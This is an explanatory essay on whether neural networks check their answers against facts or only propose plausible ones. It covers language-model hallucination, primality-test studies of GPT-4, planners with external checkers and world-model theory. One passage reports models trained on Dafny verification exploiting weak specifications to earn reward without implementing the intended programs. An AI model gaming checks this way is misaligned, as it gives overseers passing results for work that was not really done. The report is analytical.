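# Whether deep learning systems check their answers against the world or only propose plausible ones

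## What it means to check an answer against the world

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure tunes the weights until the outputs score well. Chatbots, image generators, programs that write code and proofs, and some robot controllers use this method. Training usually favours outputs that resemble the examples or earn a high score, but such outputs can still be wrong, and researchers disagree about how much of this gap networks close by themselves. Some hold that a network only proposes answers, so something else has to check them. Others think that learning to predict well forces a network to build a usable model of the world. A third group agrees that such a model is needed but thinks it has to come from sight and action rather than from text.

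Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as a check. Here, checking an answer means comparing it with facts, rules or observations in a way that could lead to its rejection. A procedure that would accept every answer is not a check, even if it looks thorough.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The usual notation is p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), the probability of token x_t given all the tokens before it. A simple program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities (this is sampling), adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

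p(x_1, …, x_T) = p(x_1) × p(x_2 | x_1) × … × p(x_T | x_1, …, x_{T−1})

Suppose someone asks such a model whether 391 is prime and requests a one-word answer. The network might give "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.35, with the rest spread over other tokens. The sampling step picks a token from these probabilities without using the number 391, so any arithmetic has to happen before the network produces the probabilities.

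Pretraining first shapes those probabilities. Developers run the network over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the penalty as the cross-entropy loss, which for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the true token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The loss therefore compares the model's output with a document, so if the document calls 391 prime, training penalizes the model for favoring "No", even though "No" is correct.

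One might expect a corpus free of false sentences to solve this. It would not, according to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They split the set of plausible texts into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and compare writing a text with the easier-looking job of judging whether a text is valid. Any language model can double as a judge: count a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. They then prove that

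err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's outputs that are errors and err_iiv is how often the judge goes wrong on an even mix of valid texts and random errors. The term δ measures miscalibration, which they argue is small after pretraining. Birthdays show the force of this. They follow no pattern, and each right date has 364 wrong ones beside it, so a judge has nothing to go on for a person whose birthday the model never saw. If a fifth of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect a pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Primality is a kinder case because it follows a rule, but the network still has to have learned the rule, or something that does its work.

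After pretraining, developers commonly add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more probable. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) contrasts this with the "passive data" of pretraining, since the material comes from the model's own interactions. For our question, the reward could come from a calculator, from people's ratings, or from a reward model, a second network that predicts those ratings. Reward models can be poor stand-ins for truth, as *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) notes, and training against one may favour answers that merely sound right. Exact marking can also encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues point out that if a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, a guess with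 any chance of being right earns more on average than admitting ignorance.

### The same answer from two procedures

Suppose two systems are asked whether 391 is prime. One answers yes because 391 looks prime, since it is odd, doesn't end in 5, and isn't in the multiplication tables children learn. The other divides. A composite number must have a prime factor no larger than its square root, which for 391 is a little under 20, so the system only needs to try 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. The first six leave a remainder, but 17 goes into 391 exactly 23 times, so the system answers no.

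When asked about 397, the same two systems both answer yes. The number also looks prime, and it is, since all eight divisions leave a remainder. Someone who sees only the answers can't tell which system did any arithmetic. A thousand more questions would not help if they were all about primes.

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave 500 prime numbers to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, from March and June of that year, and asked whether each number was prime. Accuracy fell from 98% to 2%, an apparent collapse that made the news, for instance in Confino's *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem…* (2023). *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes a rerun with 500 composite numbers, in which the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so neither version's answers depended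 much on whether the number was prime. Both versions are long obsolete, but testing only on primes would be just as misleading with a current model.

Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a feature like "looks prime" that predicts the right output in training but isn't the reason the output is right. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, an essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes a network for classifying photographs of skin lesions that had learned to associate rulers with cancer, because the malignant lesions in its training set were more likely to have a ruler beside them.

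### Where a check can happen

There are four places to look for a check: the score used in training, the network's internal computation, the text a model writes before its answer, and the world outside the model.

During training, a grader can check a network's answers against arithmetic. If the network answers "No" when asked whether 391 is prime, the grader can confirm this by division and reward the answer. But the network receives only a score, and the grader is no longer used once training ends. The network may have learned a way of dividing, or it may have memorized which numbers earned which answer. Only testing it on new numbers can show which.

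A check inside the network would be harder to spot. The network might compute the remainder of 391 divided by 17 in one pass through its layers and use it to choose the next token. One pass can do only a limited amount of computation. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, draw on theoretical results about the transformer, the network design behind most language models. If standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, a transformer cannot determine in a single step whether a large enough number is prime. This limit may well not apply to a number as small as 391, since a network could store the answer.

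Writing out steps loosens the constraint. Each token becomes input for the next pass, so a model can do one division, write the remainder and continue. This intermediate text is called chain of thought. Zhang and colleagues found that when GPT-4 and ChatGPT were asked yes/no questions directly, they gave their answer in the first token over 95% of the time. In one case GPT-4 answered that 9677 was not prime and justified this with 13 × 745 = 9677, though the product is 9685. When asked in a separate session whether 13 divides 9677, it answered no. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question reduced the error rate on primes to 10% or less.

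Written steps are not always a check, however. In one of the 2023 transcripts, GPT-4 correctly listed the primes it needed to try on 19997, up to 139, then stated that none of them divides it without showing any division. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* says that written remainders would be clear evidence of work, but acknowledges that a response stating only, for each prime in turn, that it does not divide 19997 would be hard to classify.

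A check outside the model can use a calculator, a proof checker, a person or the physical world. Anyone with 391 pebbles can lay them in rows of 17 and see that none are left over. Some checks take much more effort than others. One multiplication confirms that 391 is 17 × 23, while confirming that 397 is prime takes eight divisions. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the extreme example of a new diet, which anybody can propose in a sentence but which takes years to test. The reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton (2001) observed that it is easy to write that there is a book on the table, but very complex to spell out the sights and touches that would verify it.

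The procedure known as generate-and-test combines a source of proposals with a check. In their Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon (1976), two founders of AI research, described problem solving as generating possible solutions "one after another" until one satisfies the test that defines the problem. On their account, intelligence lies in arranging for good candidates to come early. Trial division is an example of generate-and-test, since it tries 2, 3, 5 and so on as divisors until one leaves no remainder. A language model that uses a calculator to check its guesses is another example.

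A system can also check its answers while relying on parts of itself that it never checks. IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, verified its choice of move by searching through the positions that could follow, but it scored those positions with a function that people had tuned and that it never assessed. Sutton (2001), in *Verification, The Key to AI*, contrasts Deep Blue with the backgammon program TD-Gammon, which assessed and improved its own scoring function.

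### Grounding and small-scale models

A calculator compares symbols with other symbols, which raises the older question of what connects any of them to the world. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the meaning of symbols could belong to a system itself instead of being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He gave the example of a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unknown signs. Harnad was criticizing symbolic AI, which manipulates symbols by explicit rules. He thought neural networks might be part of the solution, because they could learn to connect names with sensory input. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) extends the question to neural networks.

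Grounding here means that a system's outputs depend on the things they are about, so that when those things change, the outputs change accordingly. If the question is whether a number is prime, replacing 397 with 391 should change the answer from yes to no, but a system that judges by how the number looks gives the same answer for both. Grounding is not enough for checking, however, since a thermostat responds to the room's temperature but never tests whether its thermometer is right.

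Whether a system checks its answers is a separate question from whether it is conscious. The two are easy to confuse because Harnad drew on John Searle's Chinese Room, an argument about whether a computer could have a mind. *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad's published dialogue with GPT-4, distinguishes the grounding problem from the "hard problem" of consciousness. If a machine divides 391 by 17 to check an answer, the result could have shown the answer to be wrong whether or not the machine feels anything.

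The idea that a mind might test things internally goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), he proposed that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head can try out alternatives there and pick the best before acting. An engineer can reject a weak bridge design without building it and sending a train across. Craik broke the process into three steps: translate events into symbols, reason to further symbols, then translate back into events, or at least recognise that events match the prediction. His favourite comparison was Kelvin's tide predictor, whose pulleys and levers look nothing like the sea but combine oscillations as tides do. He warned that any working model is bound to break down somewhere. Trying an alternative inside the model therefore doesn't check it against the world, which happens only in the third step, with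 the return to events.

Current research on world models formalizes this. The core is a state, meaning the facts about a situation that determine what can happen next, and a transition rule p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t), which gives the probability of each next state given the present state and an action. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) adds a model of what the system observes in each state and a model of reward. In the pebble example, the state is the number of pebbles not yet laid out, the action is to lay a row of 17, and the rule subtracts 17. Applying the rule 23 times takes the count from 391 to zero without anyone having to lay out real pebbles.

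Definitions of a world model vary, and fitting the formula alone settles little. *From Tokens to States* (2026) shows that every language model fits it trivially if the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, since the transition then just appends the token to the text. That is a model of a growing document, not of anything the text describes, such as pebbles. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) ask for less in that they require a network to represent only the state, not the effects of actions. But they also require more than perfect performance, because a look-up table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe without containing anything worth calling a model of the game.

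### Representing, using and testing

Arguments about world models often conflate whether a network represents some fact about the world, whether it uses that representation, and whether it tests its output. Evidence on one of these questions can leave the others unanswered.

To find out what a network represents, researchers train a probe, a small model that reads a particular fact from the network's internal activity. A probe's success doesn't by itself show that the network represents the fact, because the probe may work it out itself. In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026), a decoder recovered the state of affairs in short synthetic stories from a language model's inner layers with 98.1% accuracy. A control given only the raw input embeddings of each sentence, before the network had put any of them in context, reached 98.5%, so the decoder could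 keep track of the story by itself.

A system uses an internal state only if that state affects its behaviour. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, stress that a state can carry relevant information in a convenient format and still play no part in behaviour. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call such representations inert. They produced some by showing models a random walk over a hidden grid with an arbitrary word in each square. The models' internal activity came to mirror the grid's layout, but when asked to apply a rule such as "two squares down", models with downloadable weights were right only about 40% of the time on a four-by-four grid. Some of them exceeded 75% when the prompt gave the coordinates, so the rule was not the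 main obstacle.

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, then put worked examples from other grids before a task of this kind. Accuracy rose, although a probe could read the grid from the model's internal activity no better than before. Erasing the grid from that activity harmed predictions more with the worked examples than without them, so the examples had made the model rely more on a representation it already had.

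A network that computes a zero remainder and therefore outputs "No" has used what it represents, but it has not tested an answer. A test needs a proposed answer, such as "391 is prime", and a comparison that can reject it. A model can have the ability to test its answers without using it. In 2023, GPT-4 recognised 87% of its own false supporting claims as wrong when shown them one at a time, but it had still built its answers on them. A program can also test proposals without knowing much about the subject. One that picks divisors at random and passes each to a calculator has almost no model of arithmetic in the part that proposes, but it will eventually find that 17 divides 391.

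## The view that networks propose answers and something else must check them

Generate-and-test needs a source of proposals and a way to test them, and some researchers think deep learning has supplied only the proposals. Richard Sutton argued this in a 2026 talk, *AI Creativity and Discovery*. He says discovery requires variation, evaluation and selective retention, meaning that a system produces different options, tests them and keeps using the ones that work. He finds this pattern in evolution and the scientific method, and also in planning, search and reinforcement learning. In his view, a network trained to imitate examples supplies the variation, but once it is running it can't tell which of its new outputs are good. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* quotes him as saying of a new idea that "if its value is unrecognized, it flickers away and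 is lost".

Sutton accepts that imitation can be useful. A summary, for example, shouldn't contain new facts, and a mimic can be faster or cheaper than the thing it mimics. But he argues that when a model's output is good, the quality usually comes from the material it learned from. Nothing has tested output that goes beyond that material, and on a factual question people call such output a hallucination.

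Sutton had given a reason for this in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025). He argued that a model trained on text has no goal, so nothing makes one continuation the right thing to say. A system that predicts what will happen next can compare its prediction with what happens, whereas a language model predicts what a person would say. Patel objected that models working on a mathematics problem often notice that an approach is wrong and start again. Sutton replied that they still would not be surprised by events or change because of them. His reply shifts from checking to learning, but a procedure can check an answer without learning from it, as trial division does when it rejects "391 is prime".

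### The systems Sutton exempts

Sutton is criticizing what he calls ordinary generative AI, models that don't evaluate their own output when they run. He exempts DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs in a formal language, and Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. According to The Decoder, he considers such systems capable of "true creativity and true discovery" because they also have a way to evaluate their output. A Go move can be judged by whether it improves the chance of winning, a proof step by whether a proof checker accepts it, and code by whether it passes its tests. This feedback lets the system keep its better proposals and build on them.

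In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he added that these domains already come with a model. People know how the pieces move in a game, and the proof checker Lean determines how each step changes the state of a proof. He thinks the field lacks a system that learns such a model and then plans with it. He allowed that there might be a counterexample, and DeepMind's MuZero, which learned to predict the course of Atari games well enough to plan in them, looks like one.

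AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is also on Sutton's list but fits less well. It learned from structures that laboratories had already determined. When it runs, it outputs a shape and a confidence estimate, but it doesn't compare the shape with a real protein. Either AlphaFold doesn't belong on the list or, as Sutton's opponents would say, evaluation during training can be enough.

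### What an answer should sound like

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a similar distinction in a 2023 interview, reported in Tangermann's *AI Expert Says ChatGPT Is Way Stupider Than People Realize*. He said language models are good at "saying what an answer should sound like", which is different from what it should be. For example, "Yes, 391 is prime" sounds right but is false. Newsweek's *The Myth Buster* connects Brooks's opinion to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit, which someone can produce without any view of the truth, whereas a liar has to think he knows it. Put this way, the claim can be tested, because it implies that if the facts change but a good answer would still sound the same, a model's answers should not follow the facts.

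Brooks and others had long argued that human language rests on experience outside language, and that a program without such experience therefore couldn't keep up a human-like performance. ChatGPT did, and in *Three Things That LLMs Have Made Us Rethink*, Brooks calls those arguments "challenged or broken" and says he doesn't yet know how to fix them. He still believes that a machine needs physical grounding to understand as people do.

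In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument that text alone is not enough. They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between a form and what a speaker uses it to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, because its data never include what speakers use the form to communicate. They imagine two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages and eventually starts answering in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander faces an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't work out what advice would help because it has never seen a bear or a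 stick.

Bender and Koller's second example, which is closer to checking, is a model that trains on all the Java programs on a public website but never sees what any program does when it runs. They think it would be unreasonable to expect the model to run a new program and give the right output. They consider the objection that published code includes unit tests, small programs that state what output a piece of code should give for a certain input. They agree that a learner might get at the meaning of Java from these tests if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them, but say it would then no longer be learning from form alone. The argument therefore applies far better to pretraining on text than to a model that developers go on to train by running its code.

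Language models get many facts right, and a defender of the view has to explain how. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, propose that the models circumvent the grounding problem instead of solving it. People who had contact with the world wrote the training text, and that contact left regularities in it. "Paris is the capital of France" is a probable sentence largely because so many people had reason to write it, and a model can reproduce that regularity without access to Paris.

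They make this precise by comparing two routes from a question h to a set of claims about the world. P_human(h) contains what a well-informed person could conclude from reliable texts, and P_AI(h) contains what a reader would take the model's output to assert. The model is sound on that question if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

and it hallucinates if it asserts anything outside the human set. The standard is what people have written, not how things are. If every reliable source repeated the same mistake, a model that repeated it too would count as sound. The person's side of the diagram has one more arrow, from the person directly to the world, and the model's side has no counterpart to it.

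Floridi, Jia and Tohmé don't think cameras or robot bodies would supply the missing arrow, because a network would still be processing digital representations of the scene. They require experience of the kind people have, in addition to grounding in the sense used so far. But a camera image changes when somebody moves the cup, and a robot that reaches for the new position depends on the cup in the way checking requires. A system could find out that it had missed the cup without having human-like experience.

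### A planner built around outside checkers

If models are good at suggesting answers but bad at confirming them, something else can do the confirming. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) borrow a distinction from the philosophy of science between discovery, which is thinking of a hypothesis, and justification, which is testing it. A wet lawn suggests rain, but a sprinkler would explain it too, so somebody has to check. In their account, language models suggest hypotheses without testing them, unless developers attach another system that does the testing.

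Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, turned this division into a design called LLM-Modulo. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) applied it to problems such as Blocks World, in which a robot hand moves one block at a time. Suppose block A is on block B, block C is beside them, and the goal is to put B on C. The procedure would run as follows.

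1. The language model reads the problem and proposes a plan: pick up B and put it on C.
2. A translator, which can be a language model too, rewrites the plan in the formal notation that the checkers use.
3. A set of checkers, or critics, examines the plan. Hard critics test whether it is correct. In Blocks World this is the job of VAL, a program that goes through the plan using a formal description of what each action requires and what it changes. VAL rejects the first step, because the hand can't pick up B while A is on top of it. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and these may themselves be language models.
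4. A controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt. The feedback can be a bare "try again", a single fault or a full list of faults.
5. The model proposes a new plan: put A on the table, then put B on C. The loop ends when all the hard critics accept a plan or the system has used up its allowance of rounds.

Any plan the system outputs is correct according to the formal description, however poor the model's guesses were. The description itself could be wrong, so a human expert checks it once for each domain, and a language model may help draft it. After that, the experts deliberately take no part in the prompting. A person who knows the answer and keeps prompting until the model reaches it is doing the checking, as the questioners did for Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading their body language. Kambhampati's *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*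 (2024) points out that such prompting also wouldn't help with a problem whose answer the person doesn't know.

Within 15 rounds, the loop solved 82% of Blocks World problems and 70% of problems in Logistics, a domain about moving packages. GPT-4 had solved 210 of 600 Blocks World problems (35%) on a first attempt without examples. If each round independently had that chance of success, 15 rounds would solve more than 99% of the problems (1 − 0.65^15). The actual figure was well below that, so some problems must have stayed hard for the model however often VAL rejected its plans.

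This is much clearer in Mystery Blocks World, which has the same rules as Blocks World but misleading names for the actions and objects. The names make no difference to a conventional planning program, but GPT-4 solved only 1 of 600 problems on a first attempt, and the loop reached only about 10%. A checker can reject every bad plan, but it can't make the model produce a good one. Similarly, in travel planning, Kambhampati and colleagues report about six times the baseline performance with at most ten rounds, but the best earlier methods had reached only 0.7% with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

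They also had the model act as its own critic on the task of colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. GPT-4's criticism made the results worse than no criticism, because the model rejected correct colourings it had already found and went on to a wrong one. These models are long obsolete, and the percentages are a poor guide to how current ones perform. The explanation from Kambhampati and colleagues has held up better. They argue that there is no reason to expect useful criticism from a model unless its training included corrections as well as correct answers. In a footnote, they accept that one could train a model to verify plans if one gave up the guarantee.

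### Whether errors must compound

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, has argued that generating text one token at a time is bound to fail at length. In a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) lets e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is correct only if every token stays inside, so

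P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e = 0.01 and n = 100 this gives 0.99^100, or about 0.37. At a thousand tokens it is roughly 1 in 23,000. LeCun calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" in his slide.

Multiplying the probabilities in this way assumes that errors are independent and that none are ever repaired. LeCun states the first assumption explicitly in his 2025 slides, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. If the system instead repairs 90% of its errors as they occur, the chance of a lasting error per step falls to 0.001, and the chance of completing 100 steps without one is about 0.90 (0.999^100). Over 1,000 steps that chance falls to about 0.37, the same as for 100 steps without repair, so this rate of repair allows runs ten times as long but doesn't remove the decay.

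If the system can also go back and fix old errors, the decay can stop altogether. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, suggests treating a run as either on track or off track, with some chance of getting back at each step. If the chance of leaving the track is 1% per step and the chance of returning is 50%, the probability of being on track settles at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.01), or about 98%, however long the run continues. Miranda offers this as a hypothesis to test on systems that combine a model with a hard checker such as Lean.

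The argument depends on what e measures. If e is the chance of a token after which no continuation could be right, repair is impossible by definition, but there can't be many such tokens when the model is free to write "that is wrong" and start again. A commenter in the online discussion *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* makes this point about chains of thought, where the probability of error can rise with a mistake and fall when the model corrects it. If e is instead the chance of an ordinary mistake, 1% may be realistic, but such a mistake need not make the answer wrong.

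The assumption that errors are independent also fails, and it can fail in either direction. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that only a small share of tokens, around 9% in one study they cite, depends much on distant context. Grammar and what the text has already established nearly determine the rest. If 9 tokens in 100 carry a 1% risk of error and the others carry almost none, the chance that a 100-token text is fully correct is about 0.91. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the quantities in their formula together on one task.

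But a mistake that stays in the text can cause more mistakes. GPT-4, for example, called 9677 composite and then invented a factorisation to match. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough model in which the failure rate at step t is q(1 + c)^(t−1), where q is the rate after a clean start and c is the influence of earlier errors. If q were 1% and c were 0.02, the rate at step 100 would be about 7%. These values are illustrative, since the paper doesn't fit the formula to data.

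LeCun's lecture listed mathematics among the things such models are not good for. In the 2025 interview, Patel pointed out that a language model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where one bad step can spoil a long solution. That result is hard to reconcile with a constant rate of uncorrected error. The formula is still a fair warning about a system that never rechecks its earlier steps, but it doesn't show that corrections must come from outside the network.

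Any checker can make two kinds of mistake, and they have different consequences. *Verify to Amplify* (2026), a theoretical paper on models trained to judge reasoning steps, notes that accepting a wrong step lets the system build on it, while rejecting a right step often requires only another attempt. A checker for long arguments should therefore be strict.

### When evaluation moves into training

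The main reply to the whole view is that developers no longer train models by imitation alone. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, has all three of Sutton's parts: the model's several attempts provide variation, an external signal evaluates them, and the weights retain what succeeded. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) adds that the method is especially powerful in mathematics and programming, where a tool can check whether the work is valid.

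Training a model on graded answers could give it a habit of checking. If dividing by 17 before answering earns more reward than guessing, the trained model will tend to divide even when no grader is present, and it can then use the remainder to correct its first guess.

However, the habit can be no better than the grader that shaped it. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose tools can prove that a program meets a formal specification. The reward for verified programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some of the gain came from models exploiting weak specifications without implementing the intended solution. For example, a specification that asks only for a sorted list would accept a program that always returns an empty one. In such cases the verifier works correctly, but the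 specification leaves out part of what the program was meant to do.

Proposer and checker are also harder to separate than they were in 2024. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) had a language model write small Python programs to check answers, then used a search to refine the set until its verdicts matched a collection of labelled examples. Giving a model these programs as a tool raised its accuracy by up to 17 percentage points. A network wrote the programs, although they run outside it and the labels also came from outside.

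This view leaves open whether a model can learn to check its own answers or needs a separate checker. Kambhampati's footnote allows for a trained verifier, though it would lack the guarantee. Sutton's position is less clear. His 2026 talk criticises models that don't evaluate their output when they run, which wouldn't apply to a model that had learned to do so. But he told Patel that mathematics is a special case, because there a system only has to compute the consequences of its assumptions, while the physical world "has to be learned". According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, he asked at MIT in May 2026 for agents that can tell for themselves that they are doing well and that go on learning while in use. A model with fixed weights could evaluate its output without continuing to learn.

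A network that learned to check its answers because an outside grader marked them still seems to be doing the checking itself, just as a pupil who learned to check her sums because a teacher marked her homework is the one checking them in the exam. If every successful check inside a network counted as "something else" because of how the network learned it, the view would be true by definition and would predict nothing. The substantive question is whether the learned checking still works on problems unlike the ones the grader marked.

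### What would count against the view

A fair test would give a model no tools, set it problems of a kind that no grader had scored in training, and compare its first proposals with its final answers. The results would count against the view if the model overturned its wrong proposals far more often than its right ones, and if that difference disappeared when experimenters blocked the steps that seem to do the checking. A further control would be to change the names in the problems, as Mystery Blocks World does. The model's checking should still work after this change only if it follows the rules of the problem rather than relying on familiar wording.

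No success rate could refute Kambhampati's point about guarantees, since a model that is right 99.9% of the time still offers no proof that the next plan will work. Refuting it would require a proof about the network itself. Performance is even less able to refute the claim by Floridi, Jia and Tohmé that models only circumvent the grounding problem. They would deny that a robot has grounding even if it felt a cup slip and corrected its grip, so their argument can't be used to predict whether the robot will drop the cup.

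## The view that learning to predict builds a model of the world

According to Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, language models get facts right because of regularities people left in the text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same regularities. He thinks a network can predict text very well only if it represents whatever led people to write it. In a conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he called text "a projection of the world" and said that a network trained to predict it learns a compressed, usable representation of people and their situations. If he is right, Bender and Koller's octopus could work out a good deal about bears and sticks, provided it intercepted enough messages of enough kinds.

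Sutskever's example is a detective novel. On the last page, the detective is about to name the culprit, and the network has to predict the next word. Familiarity with English is enough to predict that a name comes next, but predicting the right name seems to require following the clues.

The idea goes back to OpenAI's early years, when Sutskever hoped that a network forced to compress its data would discover the structure in it. A better predictor is also a better compressor, because a token to which a model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store. He was encouraged by an early result in which OpenAI trained a small network only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and a single unit inside it came to track whether the review was favourable.

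Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, makes a similar argument against people who call chatbots glorified autocomplete. "To do auto-complete properly, you have to understand how the world works," he says in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*. In *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI’s abilities* (Buntz, 2024), he explains that an old autocomplete program could look up what usually follows "fish and" and suggest "chips". He contrasts this with a modern network, which converts the words into features, such as being large and carnivorous for both "lion" and "tiger". These features then interact to predict the features of the next word, and Hinton says "that is understanding". This definition is defensible, but a network could meet it and still get its facts wrong.

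Sutton complained that a language model predicts what a person would say, not what will happen. Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel that predicting people well means understanding the thoughts and feelings behind their behaviour. He said a good enough network might even extrapolate to what someone wiser than any of its sources would say.

He claims that learning to predict builds a model of the world inside the network, but not that prediction alone makes the network truthful. In the Nvidia conversation he says that a pretrained network continues text as some random page on the internet might, and that a second stage of training has to teach it to be truthful and helpful. If the network represents the facts, later training could teach it to use them, and perhaps to check its answers against them.

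### A good predictor and the best one

The argument says what the best predictor must contain, but real networks are only good predictors. Their average loss per token splits into two parts:

L = H + D

H is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that remains even for someone who has the true probabilities. D is the extra loss from using the wrong ones, and it is zero only for the best possible predictor. A small D doesn't show which tokens the network still gets wrong.

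Suppose the detective novel has 100,000 tokens and eight suspects. A network that knows the suspects but follows none of the clues could give each name a probability of 1/8, for a loss of about 2.08 (the natural logarithm of 8) on the token that names the culprit. A network that solves the crime would have a loss near zero on that token. Averaged over the whole book, the difference is about 0.00002 per token. A network can therefore predict the novel extremely well without being able to work out who committed the crime.

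Defenders can reply that training covers an enormous number of texts, and that once a network has learned the easy patterns, it can improve only by predicting hard tokens like the culprit's name better. That is a reasonable forecast about further training, but it doesn't follow from a network's loss already being low.

Another difficulty is that different mechanisms can fit the same data. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a system that learned to play the video game Breakout very well, but whose performance collapsed when researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels. Similarly, a language model that seemed able to judge whether one sentence implied another had relied largely on how many words the two shared. Defenders of the view emphasise variety because varied text should make any one shortcut less useful, but a network could learn many shortcuts, each good for one kind of text.

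Even a perfect predictor of text could not distinguish two states of the world that would lead people to write exactly the same things, however much text it learned from. It would also have to predict the mistakes in what people write.

Even people don't always need much thought to produce a good continuation. In the blog post *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (2023), which disputes Hinton's claim, the author reports spending a lot of time in research meetings doing "glorified autocomplete" in the style of a chatbot.

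Sutskever later became more cautious. In a second interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*, he still described pretraining data as the world projected by people onto text, but said that the models of 2025 "generalize dramatically worse than people". His example was a programming model that fixes one bug by introducing another and, when the user complains, brings back the first. He suspected that developers' reinforcement learning had been too narrow, and compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and is worse at everything else than a classmate who practised for 100. A system with a usable model of the program should have predicted that the second fix would restore the first bug.

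### What a sufficiently capable agent must contain

Jonathan Richens, David Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General Agents Contain World Models*, proved a theorem that avoids the step from good prediction to the best. It starts from what a system can do. They consider an agent that receives goals and chooses actions, and assume that

- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in;
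- the transition probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other;
- the agent has at least two actions to choose from;
- for every goal of up to n steps in a broad class, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance.

Under these conditions, somebody who can only set goals and watch what the agent does can recover the transition probabilities. If p is the true probability of some transition, the error of the estimate is at most

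√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof uses the agent's choices to estimate probabilities in its environment. Suppose pulling a lever opens a hatch with unknown probability p. The agent can press a red button and then try to have the hatch open at most r times in a run of pulls, or press a blue button and try to have it open more than r times. As r increases, the better choice changes from blue to red. The agent switches at a value of r close to the typical number of openings, so dividing that value by the number of pulls gives an estimate of p. With p = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.07, and for goals a hundred times as long it is at most about 0.007.

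An agent can't make these choices well unless its behaviour depends on p, so it must contain information about p. The need for a model comes from the longer goals, since Richens and colleagues also show that an agent that is good only at immediate, one-step goals need not contain a recoverable model of the transitions.

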